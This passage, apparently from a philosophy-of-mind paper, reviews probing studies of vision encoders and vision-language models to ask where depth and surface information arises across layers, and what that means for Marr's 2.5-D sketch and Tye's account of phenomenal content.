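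El Banani and colleagues also tested whether the networks' features could match points on an object across two photographs. Most networks did well when the viewpoint changed slightly but badly when it changed a lot. Stable Diffusion, for example, confused one chair leg with another that appeared in a similar place in the picture. The researchers concluded that the features are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent". This is roughly what one would expect if the networks contain viewer-centred descriptions of surfaces but no good object-centred ones. Poor matching could have other causes, though, because the test used the features directly and didn't train a probe for object-centred information.

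The study can't identify which layer contains surface information, because each probe received features from several layers at once. This design suited El Banani and colleagues' question, which was whether the information was present anywhere in the network. But a probe that pools layers can succeed even if no single layer is enough. Suppose one layer contains the sum of a patch's depth and its brightness, and another contains only the brightness. Neither layer alone gives the depth, but a pooled probe can recover it by subtracting the brightness from the sum.

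Pooling layers can also hide a decline in how easily depth can be read from them. Zhou and colleagues trained a probe on layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of DINOv2 together and measured how much weight it gave each one. Layers 12 and 18 received about 72% of the weight and layer 24 only 10%. The probe's high overall score did not show that depth had become harder to read by the last layer.

### What a good score can hide

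In pictures of rooms, the floor is usually at the bottom, close to the camera at the lower edge, and faces upwards. Image tokens carry their patches' positions from the start, so a probe can learn these regularities without using anything the network has computed about the scene. El Banani and colleagues saw signs of this in CLIP. Its predicted normals looked blurry but roughly right for rooms, and clearly wrong for objects, which appeared in too many poses for such rules to work.

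The standard control is to repeat the test on an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, did this with a 12-layer vision transformer trained only to sort photographs into ImageNet categories. A linear probe on layer 8 predicted the depth of patches in NYU Depth V2 with an average error of 0.88 metres, compared with 1.12 metres for the same layer of the untrained network. Training reduced the error by about 22%, which means that much of the probe's apparent success required no learning by the network. Sanghavi attributes most of the untrained network's score to the positions of the patches.

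Sanghavi also probed for edges and found them easiest to read at layers 5 and 6. This suggests a progression from edges to depth, as in Marr's theory, but the gap between the peaks is weak evidence for it because the depth probe had the same error at layer 5 as at layer 8, to four decimal places. The early layers provide better evidence. By layer 3, the edge probe had made 96% of its total improvement over the starting layer, but the depth probe had made only 20%.

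A probe may predict depth better from a trained network than from an untrained one just because the trained network represents brightness or texture more clearly, and these can be used to guess depth. *RegimeVGGT* (2026) addresses this problem for VGGT, a network that reconstructs scenes from several photographs. The paper scores each layer by how much better a probe does with that layer's features than with simple cues from the image.

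Tilting the camera would be another useful control. When the camera is level, the normal of the floor is (0, 1, 0). If the camera points down by 20 degrees, the same floor has the normal (0, 0.94, 0.34) relative to the camera. A probe that has only learned that floors point up will be wrong by 20 degrees, while a viewer-centred description of the surface should give the new direction.

The probe's own complexity can mislead as well. A large enough probe could work out depth from the pixels, as MiDaS does, so its success at an early layer would show little about what the network had computed. A very simple probe can make the opposite mistake by missing information that is there. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared three probes, each with access to the same four layers. The linear probe read each token separately. The second probe also read tokens separately but could do more complicated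 calculations, and the third could combine tokens from different parts of the picture. The scores give the share of depth predictions within a factor of 1.25:

| Encoder | Linear probe | More complex probe, one token at a time | Probe that combines tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| iBOT | 82.0% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 60.3% | 63.9% | 70.2% |

This comparison also bears on Tye's requirement that sensory outputs be maplike. In DINOv2, a patch's own tokens contain nearly all the depth information that any of the probes recovered. Combining tokens helps more with MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. MAE's depth information seems to be spread over several tokens, so it forms a less orderly map.

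### Changing the depth signal

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a layer contains information, not that the network uses it. An image classifier might preserve depth information at layer 8 as a by-product of another computation and never use it. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change it inside the network and see what else changes.

Sanghavi tried two interventions. The first removed the part of each token's vector that the depth probe reads. If *h* is the vector and *w* is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the probe uses, the new vector is

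*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*.

Removing this direction raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction had little effect at most layers. Sanghavi concludes that the network concentrates depth information in a single direction.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the result would be much the same whatever the network did. A linear probe multiplies the vector by its weights and adds a constant. Once the direction of the weights is removed from the vector, only the constant remains, so the probe predicts the same depth for every patch. A random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to the probe's direction, so removing it would change little anyway. Sanghavi acknowledges the first problem in part, noting that the test shows what the probe depends on, not what the network does. A better test would train a new probe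 after the removal. If the new probe could still recover depth, the information wasn't confined to one direction.

The other intervention, activation patching, shows more about how a change spreads. Sanghavi chose 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths and, at one layer, replaced the depth component of the first photograph's vectors with that of the second, leaving the rest unchanged. The later layers then ran as usual, and probes at those layers measured how far the predicted depth had moved towards the second photograph's. After a change at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained at layer 9, 40% at layer 10 and 18% at layer 12. After a change at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2.

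Sanghavi infers that the network partly works out depth again at each layer, but differences between the probes could also explain the result. Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so a change can stay in the vector while later layers ignore it. The next layer's probe will detect the change only if it reads a similar direction. The effect could therefore fade because the probes differ, and it could persist without the network using depth for anything.

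To show that the network uses depth, the experiment would have to measure the network's own output, as Sanghavi also says. For this classifier, that output is the category it chooses. The equivalent in a multimodal model would be to change the depth signal in the tokens that leave the encoder and see whether the model's answers about distance change. That would also be a much more direct test of the position Tye gives to sensory outputs.

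### Marr's sequence in networks trained on faces

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Marr in Face*, looked for all three of Marr's stages in one network. Their main model was a 12-layer transformer that divides a picture of a face into square windows. Tokens can attend only to others in the same window, but the windows are larger in later layers. They placed what they call graphics probes at layers 3, 5 and 11, where a window spans a quarter, a half and the whole of the picture's width, respectively.

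At each of these layers, an extra token in every window gathers information from the others. Small networks turn this information into a depth map, a map of surface colour, a camera direction and a description of the lighting. Graphics software combines these into a picture, and training adjusts the whole system until the picture resembles the original. The data consisted of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people and 19,376 images of 41 scanned heads at 13 angles from one profile to the other. The researchers kept 10% of the people for testing.

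At layer 3, the depth maps were flat, and nearly every normal pointed straight out of the picture. At layer 5, they resembled a low-relief sculpture, with features that stood out only slightly from the background. At layer 11, they had the full three-dimensional shape of a face. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the depth values varied within each face, and how much the normals varied in their forward component:

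| Layer | Variation in depth (thousandths) | Variation in normals (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 52.4 |
| 11 | 16.3 | 41.8 |

The camera direction also changed between layers. At layers 3 and 5, it was almost always at right angles to the picture, so the depth map showed the face from the viewer's position. At layer 11, the depth map showed a face looking straight ahead, and the camera direction accounted for the turn of the head. The researchers describe this as a change from a viewer-centred to an object-centred representation. Some probes at layer 5 responded mainly to faces turned left and others to faces turned right, while those at layer 11 specialised in parts such as the forehead and jaw.

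The growing windows may explain part of the sequence, since each window at layer 5 covers only a quarter of the picture's area and no token there has access to the whole head. They can't explain all of it, because Zhu and colleagues found the same progression in four other designs, including an ordinary vision transformer without windows. In that network, the variation in depth was 0.178, 0.759 and 18.7 thousandths at the low, middle and high levels.

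The training objective is a more serious problem. Probing studies normally freeze the network, but here it learned from the errors in the rendered pictures, which pushed its layers to supply depth maps, colours and camera directions. Training also compared each photograph with a second rendering, made from a mirror image of the face's shape and colour. This rewards descriptions in which the two sides of the face match, so it may encourage an object-centred description. The results show that a network can pass through stages like Marr's when its task is to rebuild faces from these components. They are much weaker evidence that an encoder like CLIP, which had no such task, does so too.

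It's also doubtful that layer 5 contains a 2.5-D sketch. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the normals varied, not whether they matched the real face. A rippled surface can have widely varying normals but almost no depth. For example, a ripple that repeats every centimetre and rises and falls by 1 millimetre tilts the surface by up to 32 degrees. The researchers say that the network creates normals at this layer to imitate shading, so the relief may be a way to produce light and dark areas in the rendered picture rather than a record of how the face's surfaces lie. Marr's sketch also represents depth, which hardly varies at layer 5.

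The restriction to faces also matters because all faces have roughly the same shape, so the network can learn one general shape and adjust it slightly for each person. When Zhu and colleagues trained a network only on faces seen from the front, even the shapes at its high level remained shallow. They conclude that a network must learn from varied viewpoints to build full three-dimensional shapes. If so, the sequence depends on the training pictures, and there is little reason to assume it would appear in a network trained on pictures of kitchens or streets.

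### A comparison with macaque face areas

One advantage of studying faces is that neuroscientists have recorded from several areas of the macaque brain that respond strongly to them. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing* (2020), Ilker Yildirim, Mario Belledonne and colleagues compared these areas with an artificial network. Their inverse-graphics network does the reverse of graphics software, estimating a face's shape, surface colour, lighting and viewpoint from a picture. They trained it on computer-generated faces, for which these properties were known.

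The researchers compared the network with the brain by checking which pictures produced similar responses in each. For example, if two pictures of different people facing left produce similar activity in one brain area, they should also produce similar activity in the corresponding layer. Successive layers of the network matched successive face areas, and they matched better than the layers of networks trained to identify people. The network also reproduced the hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like a face that bulges outwards. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the middle face areas represent something like a 2.5-D sketch of the face, and that later areas represent its shape and colour in a way that depends less on viewpoint.

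This is better evidence about brains than about artificial vision. The network was given the correct three-dimensional descriptions during training, so its results can't show that an encoder would develop them by itself. A similar pattern of responses also doesn't prove that a brain area and a layer represent the same features. But if Yildirim and colleagues are right about the middle face areas, the finding complicates the use of Marr's theory to interpret Tye. These areas are in the temporal lobe and send signals to later areas that help to recognise individuals. So, at least for faces, a 2.5-D description may be a step within recognition rather than the final product that vision delivers to the rest of the mind.

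## Separating surface information from category information

A probe may be able to read depth from a layer that also carries plenty of information about what the objects are. Tye places phenomenal content before anything is classified under concepts, so a good depth score at layer 19 of CLIP's encoder doesn't show that his theory would place phenomenal content there.

The classifier that Sanghavi studied shows how the two can overlap. At its last layer, just before the network chooses a label, the depth probe was wrong by 0.99 metres on average. That is worse than the 0.88 metres at layer 8, but the same layer of the untrained network gave 1.09 metres. Sanghavi says depth "collapses" at the last layer, yet about 40% of the benefit of training at layer 8 is still there. (Edges come much closer to collapsing. The probe's score falls to 0.617, against 0.593 for the untrained network.)

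### What could count as a concept

Whether a layer comes before classification depends on what counts as a model applying a concept. For Tye, a concept is at minimum a representation stored in memory that its owner can apply to sensory input. *Concept Possession Isn’t Good Enough*, a blog post, notes that Tye requires sensory content to be ready to affect beliefs, and infers that the subject must already possess concepts matching what she experiences. The inference may go too far, since Tye thinks people see shades they have no concepts for. But the post is right that we should look at whether a state uses concepts. For a vision model, this means finding where it applies a stored representation of mugs, because merely having one doesn't settle which layers come before classification.

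The class vectors of an image classifier fit Tye's wording best, but matching an input against stored vectors is a very weak requirement for applying a concept. In every layer of CLIP's large encoder, the small network that processes each token begins by comparing it with 4,096 stored vectors. If that were enough, the encoder would be applying concepts from its first layer, and detecting an edge could count as classifying. Bermúdez and Macpherson set out a much stricter view, on which possessing a concept requires both sensitivity to the inferences that involve it and the ability to appreciate reasons, which takes language. A class vector for "tiger" does not meet this standard, since it plays no part in any inference.

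Caption embeddings are the vectors that CLIP's second network computes from text. They are richer than class vectors because someone can write a caption for almost anything. But LLaVA-1.5 doesn't contain that second network, so it has no caption embeddings to apply. Even in CLIP, the network computes each embedding afresh from the text it receives. Embeddings also vary with the caption's language, and concepts shouldn't. In *Blind to Position, Biased in Language*, An, Kang and colleagues (2025) searched for pictures using the same descriptions in ten languages. With SigLIP 2, the right picture came first for about 49% of the English descriptions but only 10% of the German ones.

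Words in the language model are the best of the three candidates. The model stores a vector for each word or piece of a word, and it can combine "mug" with other words about as freely as Evans's Generality Constraint requires. But it can have a word and still fail to apply it to what is in the picture.

In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed models two flat surfaces, covered in random dots, that met at a ridge or a valley, and asked for the slant in degrees. The answers clustered on a few numbers, most often 0 and 45, whatever the slant. Yet a linear probe on the tokens entering LLaVA-1.5's language model predicted the slant with an average error of about 10 degrees. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap for depth order. On one set of rendered images, a probe on the objects' representations in a Qwen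 model identified the closer object 99.0% of the time, while the model's answers were right only 42.8% of the time.

This looks a bit like Tye's argument from colour, except that nobody has a name for each of ten million shades, whereas these models can write any number of degrees but don't use those words. A model's vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to which concepts it applies to a picture.

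One could also deny that any vector is a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on nonconceptual content assumes that concepts are semantic rather than psychological, meaning that they are parts of what is thought, not items in a head or a network. On that view, a vector could at most express a concept. Tye's stored representations are psychological, so this objection doesn't apply to his theory, but people who disagree about whether concepts are semantic or psychological may describe the same layer differently.

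### A test with two sets of images

All three candidates are disputed, but a researcher can test a layer without choosing one. The test is to check whether the layer's state changes when only the kind of object changes, and whether it changes when only the surfaces do.

In the first set, the surfaces stay fixed while the kind of object changes. Graphics software can render one ball in one place, painted as an orange, a tennis ball or a Christmas bauble. The depth and orientation of every visible point are identical across the pictures. The colours have to change, because an encoder produces the same vectors when it receives the same image. So the set also needs control pairs that differ in paint but not in kind, such as a red bauble and a blue one.

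In the second set, the category stays fixed while the surfaces change. For example, the same mug might turn, or a tall mug might replace a squat one.

Let *D* be the average distance between corresponding tokens in a pair of pictures, divided by the average distance between tokens from unrelated pictures at the same layer. (Without the division, layers with larger numbers would seem more sensitive to everything.) The researcher then calculates two quantities for each layer:

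*K* = *D*(kind changed) − *D*(repainted)

*S* = *D*(surfaces changed) − *D*(repainted).

Suppose that at some layer repainting a bauble gives 0.10, changing the bauble into an orange gives 0.12, and rotating a mug gives 0.50. Then *K* is 0.02 and *S* is 0.40, so the layer is sensitive to surfaces but barely sensitive to kinds.

| Type of layer | *K*: effect of changing the kind | *S*: effect of changing the surfaces |
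|---|---|---|
| Pre-classification | Near zero | Large |
| Mixed | Clearly above zero | Clearly above zero |
| Classifying | Large | Near zero |

A mixed layer could keep surface and category information separate or tangle them together. A researcher can check by training a depth probe on oranges and testing it on tennis balls. If the probe still works, the layer represents depth in the same way for both kinds, and a conservative like Tye could treat that part of its content as phenomenal.

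*DiRGeo* (2026) does something close to this for changes in a scene, such as an object entering it or growing. The study left half of the object categories out of training and measured how much worse the results were for those categories than for the rest. The gap was small in shallow layers, but it was between 5 and 14 percentage points at the deepest layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained on labels. So how deep layers represent these changes depends partly on what is changing. The evidence was weaker for changes of colour.

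Colour needs special care because a probe may be reading the usual colour of an object's kind instead of the colour in the image. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that usual colours and object classes become readable in similar but not identical parts of an encoder. A colour probe trained on ordinary bananas could therefore succeed by recognising bananas, so the image sets should include some blue ones.

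Probes can also rely on shortcuts that are harder to foresee. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether probes could identify which side of an edge belongs to the object in front. Probes on early layers did better than chance on natural photographs but were near chance on new synthetic images, so they had probably learned cues that only happen to accompany foreground objects in photographs. The middle layers gave the best results for most of the models.

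Even a careful version of the test can't separate being a tiger from looking like one, for the reason given earlier about image classifiers. It measures how sensitive the model is to the way members of a kind look.

### What Perception Encoder's layers are good for

The most detailed evidence about which layers carry what comes from Meta's Perception Encoder. Bolya and colleagues froze its 50 layers and tried them on several tasks. For language tasks they attached a language model to three of the layers and averaged its scores on captioning and on questions about documents, pictures and videos:

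| Task | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following objects through a video | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| Depth (error, so lower is better) | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 |
| Labelling each part of a picture by kind | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 |
| Language tasks | 47, of 41, 47 and 50 | 78.1 | 75.9 |

The peaks come in roughly the order we would expect from Tye's picture, with location first, then surfaces, kinds, and language. But each peak shows only where that information is easiest to use, not where it begins or ends. Layer 41, just two layers after the peak for depth, scored 76.9 on the language tasks, better than layer 50. Most of the difference came from questions about documents and charts, where layer 41 scored 65.5 and layer 50 scored 56.6.

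Bolya and colleagues attribute the last layer's weakness to the training task. CLIP-style training optimizes a single vector for the whole picture, and building that vector seems to take several dedicated layers, which they estimate at six in a 24-layer version of the network. By the last layer of the full network, the image tokens have lost much of their spatial order.

To make the better features available at the output, the researchers retrained the encoder twice, for different purposes. In the language version, they discarded the last three layers, connected layer 47 to a 3-billion-parameter language model, and trained the whole system on 70 million examples. The encoder's last remaining layer then performed best on every type of language task. On documents and charts, the score with a larger language model rose from 60.8 to 72.4.

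That approach worked because a language model can learn to use many sorts of features. Programs for spatial tasks vary more in design, and no single layer suited them all. The spatial version therefore had two teachers, the encoder's own layer 41 and Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects without naming them. Together they raised the last layer's score for tracking objects from 42.8 to 61.5, and for labelling kinds from 38.6 to 48.9.

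With layer 41 as the only teacher, the encoder did well on depth and labelling but lagged at following objects. With SAM as the only teacher, it got better at following objects and worse at every other task, including depth. Its features were sharp at objects' edges, but two cats in the same picture no longer had similar features. Although it had lost much of its category information, the encoder wasn't left with a clean description of surfaces. This is only weak evidence that surface and category information depend on each other, because SAM's outlines don't show how depth varies within an object, so learning from them may have directly harmed the encoder's performance on depth.

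### Position in the middle layers

An and colleagues studied position in CLIP, SigLIP and several similar encoders. They cut a picture into tiles, shuffled them and ran both versions through the encoder. Then they put the tokens from the shuffled picture back in their original order and compared them with the tokens from the intact one. If *e*ᵢ is the token for patch *i* in the intact picture, *e*ᵢ′ is its counterpart and there are *n* patches, the score for a layer is

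Γ = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ′).

A score near 1 means a patch's token hardly depends on where the patch was. The middle layers scored lower, so they were more sensitive to arrangement, while the encoders' final embedding was barely affected by it. When the researchers used a middle layer to help find the region a phrase describes, the average overlap with the right region rose from 43.5% to 49.2% for one version of CLIP.

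But shuffling a picture of a mug also breaks up the mug. A token might change because its patch has moved, because its neighbours are different or because there is no longer a mug to recognise, and we can't tell from the score which of these happened. An and colleagues' other comparison avoids this problem by using pairs of pictures that show the same object in different places, so it is a good model for the second image set. In the two encoders they plotted, the similarity within a pair tended to fall from layer to layer and then jumped at the end.

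The jump matters less than it may seem for LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't use the final embedding. Position is also only part of what the 2.5-D sketch represents. A layer could encode exactly where the mug is in the picture without representing how far away it is or which way its side faces.

### Captions or images alone

Category information in an encoder may come from captions, since a caption usually says what is in a picture. Most comparisons between encoders trained on captions and encoders trained on images alone can't test this, because the caption-trained encoders also saw far more pictures. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed that difference by training a CLIP and a DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, with the same design on the same 10 million pictures, and giving the captions only to CLIP.

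With a linear probe on each, CLIP got 65.8% of ImageNet pictures right and DINO 66.4%, so captions made little difference to how well the probe could sort pictures into ordinary kinds. This also helps with the question about the tiger classifier, since DINO had never received the label "tiger" or any other. The probe was trained with labels and supplied the stored class vectors, while DINO supplied only a space in which pictures of different kinds lay far enough apart for those vectors to work.

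Captions did help with narrower categories. CLIP scored 74.7% on car models and 52.3% on bird species, compared with 54.1% and 43.0% for DINO, though DINO was slightly ahead on flowers. Liu and colleagues also looked at pairs of pictures that only one network treated as similar. The pairs CLIP treated as similar tended to share a type of object or written text, while DINO's tended to share colours and style. When the researchers put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5's design, CLIP was 7.5 points better on questions that required reading text, and the two were about equal on most other tasks.

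Liu and colleagues looked only at the encoders' final embeddings. For the order of the layers, the best comparison is again from Bolya and colleagues, who measured depth and the labelling of kinds in the same encoders. The last column shows how much the depth error grows between the best layer and the last:

| Encoder | Learned from | Best layer for depth | Best layer for kinds | Growth in depth error |
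|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | Captions | 19 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 8% |
| SigLIP | Captions | 21 of 27 | 22 of 27 | 9% |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 39 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 24% |
| AIMv2, 3B | Captions and images | 16 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 5% |
| SigLIP 2, medium | Captions and images | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 | 8% |
| SigLIP 2, giant | Captions and images | 34 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 7% |
| DINOv2, large | Images alone | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 4% |
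| DINOv2, giant | Images alone | 27 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 4% |

Training on captions seems to have more effect on how much depth information reaches the output than on the order of the peaks. The encoders trained on images alone lose the least depth information, but they also differ from the others in ways besides captions, so the table can't show that captions cause the loss.

Other results from 2026 conflict on whether spatial information appears at different depths in the two groups. *Sophon* (2026) found that probes for directions such as left and right reached about 85% in DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP, and that the information was concentrated in layers 11–20 in DINOv2 and SigLIP. But *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* found that the angles of finger joints become readable in later layers in encoders trained on images alone. Both could be right, since the angle of a joint is much harder to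 work out than left and right.

### A boundary or a gradual change

If there were a clean boundary, some layer would have a complete description of surfaces and no information about kinds. CLIP fits this worst, because the same layer is best for both surfaces and kinds. In the medium SigLIP 2, information about kinds peaks one layer before information about depth. The giant DINOv2 looks more promising, with ten layers between its peaks, but information that peaks at layer 37 may already be plentiful by layer 27, so the gap doesn't show that it was absent earlier.

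The labelling task doesn't measure only category information either. Its categories include floors and ceilings, which a probe could partly tell apart by which way they face. Some of the overlap in the table may therefore come from surface information that helps with both tasks, and measuring how much would require something like the two image sets.

Zhou and colleagues report a possible turning point halfway through the large DINOv2. Up to layer 11, a probe restricted to eight directions reads depth nearly as well as one that uses the whole vector, but from about layer 12 the restricted probe falls behind. They take this as a sign of a shift in what the network represents. Even if they are right, the shift comes too early to mark a finished sketch, because depth keeps getting easier to read until layer 21. In MAE and iBOT, they found no sharp separation between the layers where depth is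 easiest to read and those where kinds are.

Zhang and colleagues' dotted surfaces show no objects, so they help separate surface information from category information. In the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a linear probe accounted for 33% of the variation in slant after the first of 32 layers, 88% at its peak just past the middle, and 77% at the end. Surface information thus kept building up well into the network. The later decline can't be due to an object's category crowding out information about its surfaces, because the pictures contained nothing to classify. More likely, the late layers have learned to reorganise whatever they receive.

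The evidence therefore favours a gradual change in the proportion of surface to category information across layers. The early layers, where categories matter least, don't yet have good information about surfaces. In the later layers that do, category information is usually well established.

The implications for Tye depend on what "before classification" means. If it means before there is any information about kinds, probably no layer that describes surfaces well qualifies. If it means before the system applies a concept, and words are the model's concepts, then LLaVA-1.5's whole encoder qualifies, and the position of the connector picks out layer 23. The second reading is closer to Tye, who cares whether concepts are being applied, not whether someone could sort the outputs by kind. But it makes his conservatism harder to defend, because layer 23 almost certainly carries information about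 mugs as well as about their surfaces.

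## Following surface information into the language model

Layer 23 is the right place to look in LLaVA-1.5 only if visual processing is finished by then. The image tokens then pass through the 32 layers of the language model, which also move information between tokens and could still be computing how far away things are. If so, the final output of visual processing is inside the language model, and the connector is a stage in the middle of the sensory module.

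If the picture comes before the user's question, the question can't affect how the language model processes the picture, because each token takes in information only from itself and earlier tokens. At every layer, each image token produces two vectors, a key and a value. The keys determine how much weight a text token gives to each image token, and the text token receives a weighted average of the values. Text tokens get visual information only through these values, so the values are a good place to look for something in the position of Tye's sensory outputs.

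### Visual processing after the connector

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, tested the image values of LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT on six visual tasks. Most of the tests needed no training. To match parts of two pictures, for instance, the researchers simply looked for the most similar values. The results for LLaVA-OneVision, whose encoder is a retrained copy of SigLIP, are as follows, with all scores out of 100:

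| Task | Encoder's output, after the connector | Best image value in the language model | SigLIP before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background, given five examples | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Finding the object that several pictures share | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlining an object, given its class name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining an object, given a description | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
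| Matching the same part on two objects of one kind | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The best value in the language model beat the encoder's output on every task. Part of the advantage may come from selection, since the researchers picked the best result across all layers and attention heads but had only one version of the encoder's output. Selection could plausibly explain a gain of two or three points, but probably not the gains of eight or nine points on the last two tasks.

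Some of this work seems to compensate for what the encoder lost in retraining. Unmodified SigLIP did better than the retrained encoder on all six tasks, and on three of them the language model never made up the difference.

On the segmentation tasks, which involve outlining objects, the scores rose gradually to a peak at layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. Liu and colleagues say the rise covers the first two-thirds of the language model, but the model has 28 layers, so the peak is only just past halfway. On the matching tasks, most of the improvement came between layers 7 and 10. The researchers suggest that later layers mainly produce text. They also found that some image keys in the last ten layers hardly vary from one picture to another. When they stopped text tokens from using these keys, accuracy on a test for imaginary objects rose from 78.1% to 81.2%, so the information from those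 late image tokens seems to interfere with the model's answers.

None of the six tasks measures depth or surface orientation. Several depend on category information, and outlining an object from its class name also requires the values to align with the model's words. Tracking an object through a video comes closest to what Marr's early vision delivers, because it doesn't require knowing what the object is. So there is fair evidence that some visual processing continues in the language model, but not yet that this processing adds to the description of surfaces.

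The study also shows that text placed before an image can influence the image tokens. When the researchers put a sentence such as "The image is taken at nighttime" before photographs of highways at night, the score for labelling regions by kind rose from 63.4 to 68.2. The score was 63.2 with an irrelevant sentence about croissants and 62.1 with a false description. On the other tasks, relevant text raised the scores by less than one point, and false text lowered them by 1.2 points on the two tasks where the researchers tried it.

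The meaning of the text here affects what the image tokens represent, and Pylyshyn says early vision isn't subject to that sort of influence. By his standard, the image tokens inside the language model lie beyond early vision whenever informative text precedes the picture. If the picture comes first, the text can't affect the image tokens in those layers. It would be odd if the sensory module ended at a different point because a user typed the question before uploading the photograph, which is a reason not to base the boundary on encapsulation alone. Tye could accept the influence, as he does with the joggers' pain, provided the model needs no concepts to have the state.

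### When the encoder does less

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) investigates how the encoder and the language model divide the visual processing. LLaVA-1.5 and similar models with the same CLIP encoder had to identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in 567 pictures with 2,840 marked parts. A few patches of fur rarely show which part they belong to, so the task depends heavily on information from the rest of the picture.

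The researchers translated each image token into words by applying the calculation the language model normally uses to choose its next word. If the correct word came in at rank *r* in a vocabulary of *V* words, the token scored

1 − log *r* / log *V*.

With LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary of 32,000, a word in eighth place scores 0.80, and the models averaged about that or better. The researchers then blocked attention between the patches showing a part and all the other patches. The scores fell only slightly when they blocked it in the language model alone, but collapsed when they blocked it in both networks. Blocking it in the encoder alone left the scores much closer to normal than to the collapse.

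In ordinary use, the language model mostly uses visual information that CLIP has extracted, but it can do much of the extraction itself if the encoder doesn't. The ordinary case matters more for Tye's theory. When the encoder works properly, its output may still be the sensory output, even though the language model could take over some visual processing.

The recovery may not be very visual either. The other patches could still exchange information in the damaged encoder, so they may well have indicated that there was a cat. The language model could then infer that a small pointed patch next to the cat's face was an "ear" without representing any surface more accurately. The scoring method doesn't distinguish this kind of inference from a more accurate representation of the surface, because it measures only how close a token is to the right word.

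### CueClash and depth

Dan (2026) tested depth more directly in *CueClash*, by checking whether models judge relations between objects from the three-dimensional scene or the flat picture. Each computer-generated scene has four to eight simple solids on a grey floor. The model must judge whether a statement about them is true, such as that one object is taller than another or would fit through the gap between two others. For each type of statement, Dan chose a shortcut that uses only the picture, such as comparing widths in pixels, and balanced the statements so that the shortcut is right exactly half the time.

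In one scene, a pink cube is 132 pixels wide in the image, and the gap it would have to pass through is only 60. The cube looks wider than the gap because it is much closer to the camera. Measured on the floor, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it fits easily. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it didn't fit. When Dan showed them a map of the scene from above, all three answered correctly.

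At low reasoning effort, the three models judged 76–86% of the statements correctly, but they were 18–37 percentage points more accurate when the shortcut was right than when it was wrong. On one set of statements, GPT-5.5 scored 96% when the shortcut was right and 61% when it was wrong. It did worst on whether objects fit through gaps, scoring only 33% when the shortcut was wrong. More reasoning raised that to 57%. The models had little trouble with the relations themselves, since they scored 99–100% when Dan gave them the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation.

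The models' maps of the scenes from above put most objects in the right depth order but squeezed them together in depth. A map with no distortion has a depth-to-width ratio of 1. On scenes of medium difficulty, copying positions straight from the picture would give a ratio of 0.61. GPT-5.5 got 0.61, Gemini 0.63 and Opus 0.83.

People make errors in the same direction. When they judge the shape of an object lying on the ground, their answers usually fall between its true shape and the shape it projects on the retina. By Dan's reading of the evidence, they correct about half the distortion, compared with about 60% for Opus. Human phenomenal content might therefore be compressed too, so a compressed map doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a human-like description of surfaces.

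### Depth on the way through Qwen3-VL

Because nobody outside the companies can inspect those three models, Dan looked for depth inside two open ones, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes were linear and read the average of the image tokens that covered each object. Their scores are values of *R*², the share of the variation in a quantity that a set of predictions accounts for. If *d*ᵢ is the true depth of object *i*, *p*ᵢ the predicted depth and *m* the average true depth in the scene, then

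*R*² = 1 − Σ(*d*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)² / Σ(*d*ᵢ − *m*)².

Suppose three objects are 1, 2 and 3 units away and a probe predicts 1.2, 2 and 2.6. The squared errors add up to 0.2, and the squared differences between the true distances and their average add up to 2, so *R*² is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9. Always guessing the average would give an *R*² of 0.

In the 4B model, *R*² was 0.86 for the tokens entering the language model and rose to 0.93 by layer 16 of 36. In the 8B model, it rose from 0.61 to 0.89 by layer 28. This looks like good evidence that the description of depth is still being built inside the language model, particularly in the 8B model. But some of the rise may come from information that Qwen3-VL also sends directly from its encoder's middle layers to the first three layers of the language model.

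It is also unclear how much of this is depth. All the objects stand on the floor, so those higher in the picture are usually farther away. The correlation between an object's depth and its row in the picture was −0.94, so the row alone accounts for about 88% of the variation in depth. A probe that read only the row would do about as well as the probe on the tokens entering the 4B model. When Dan applied the same kind of probe to exact measurements of the picture, with no neural network involved, it scored 0.87.

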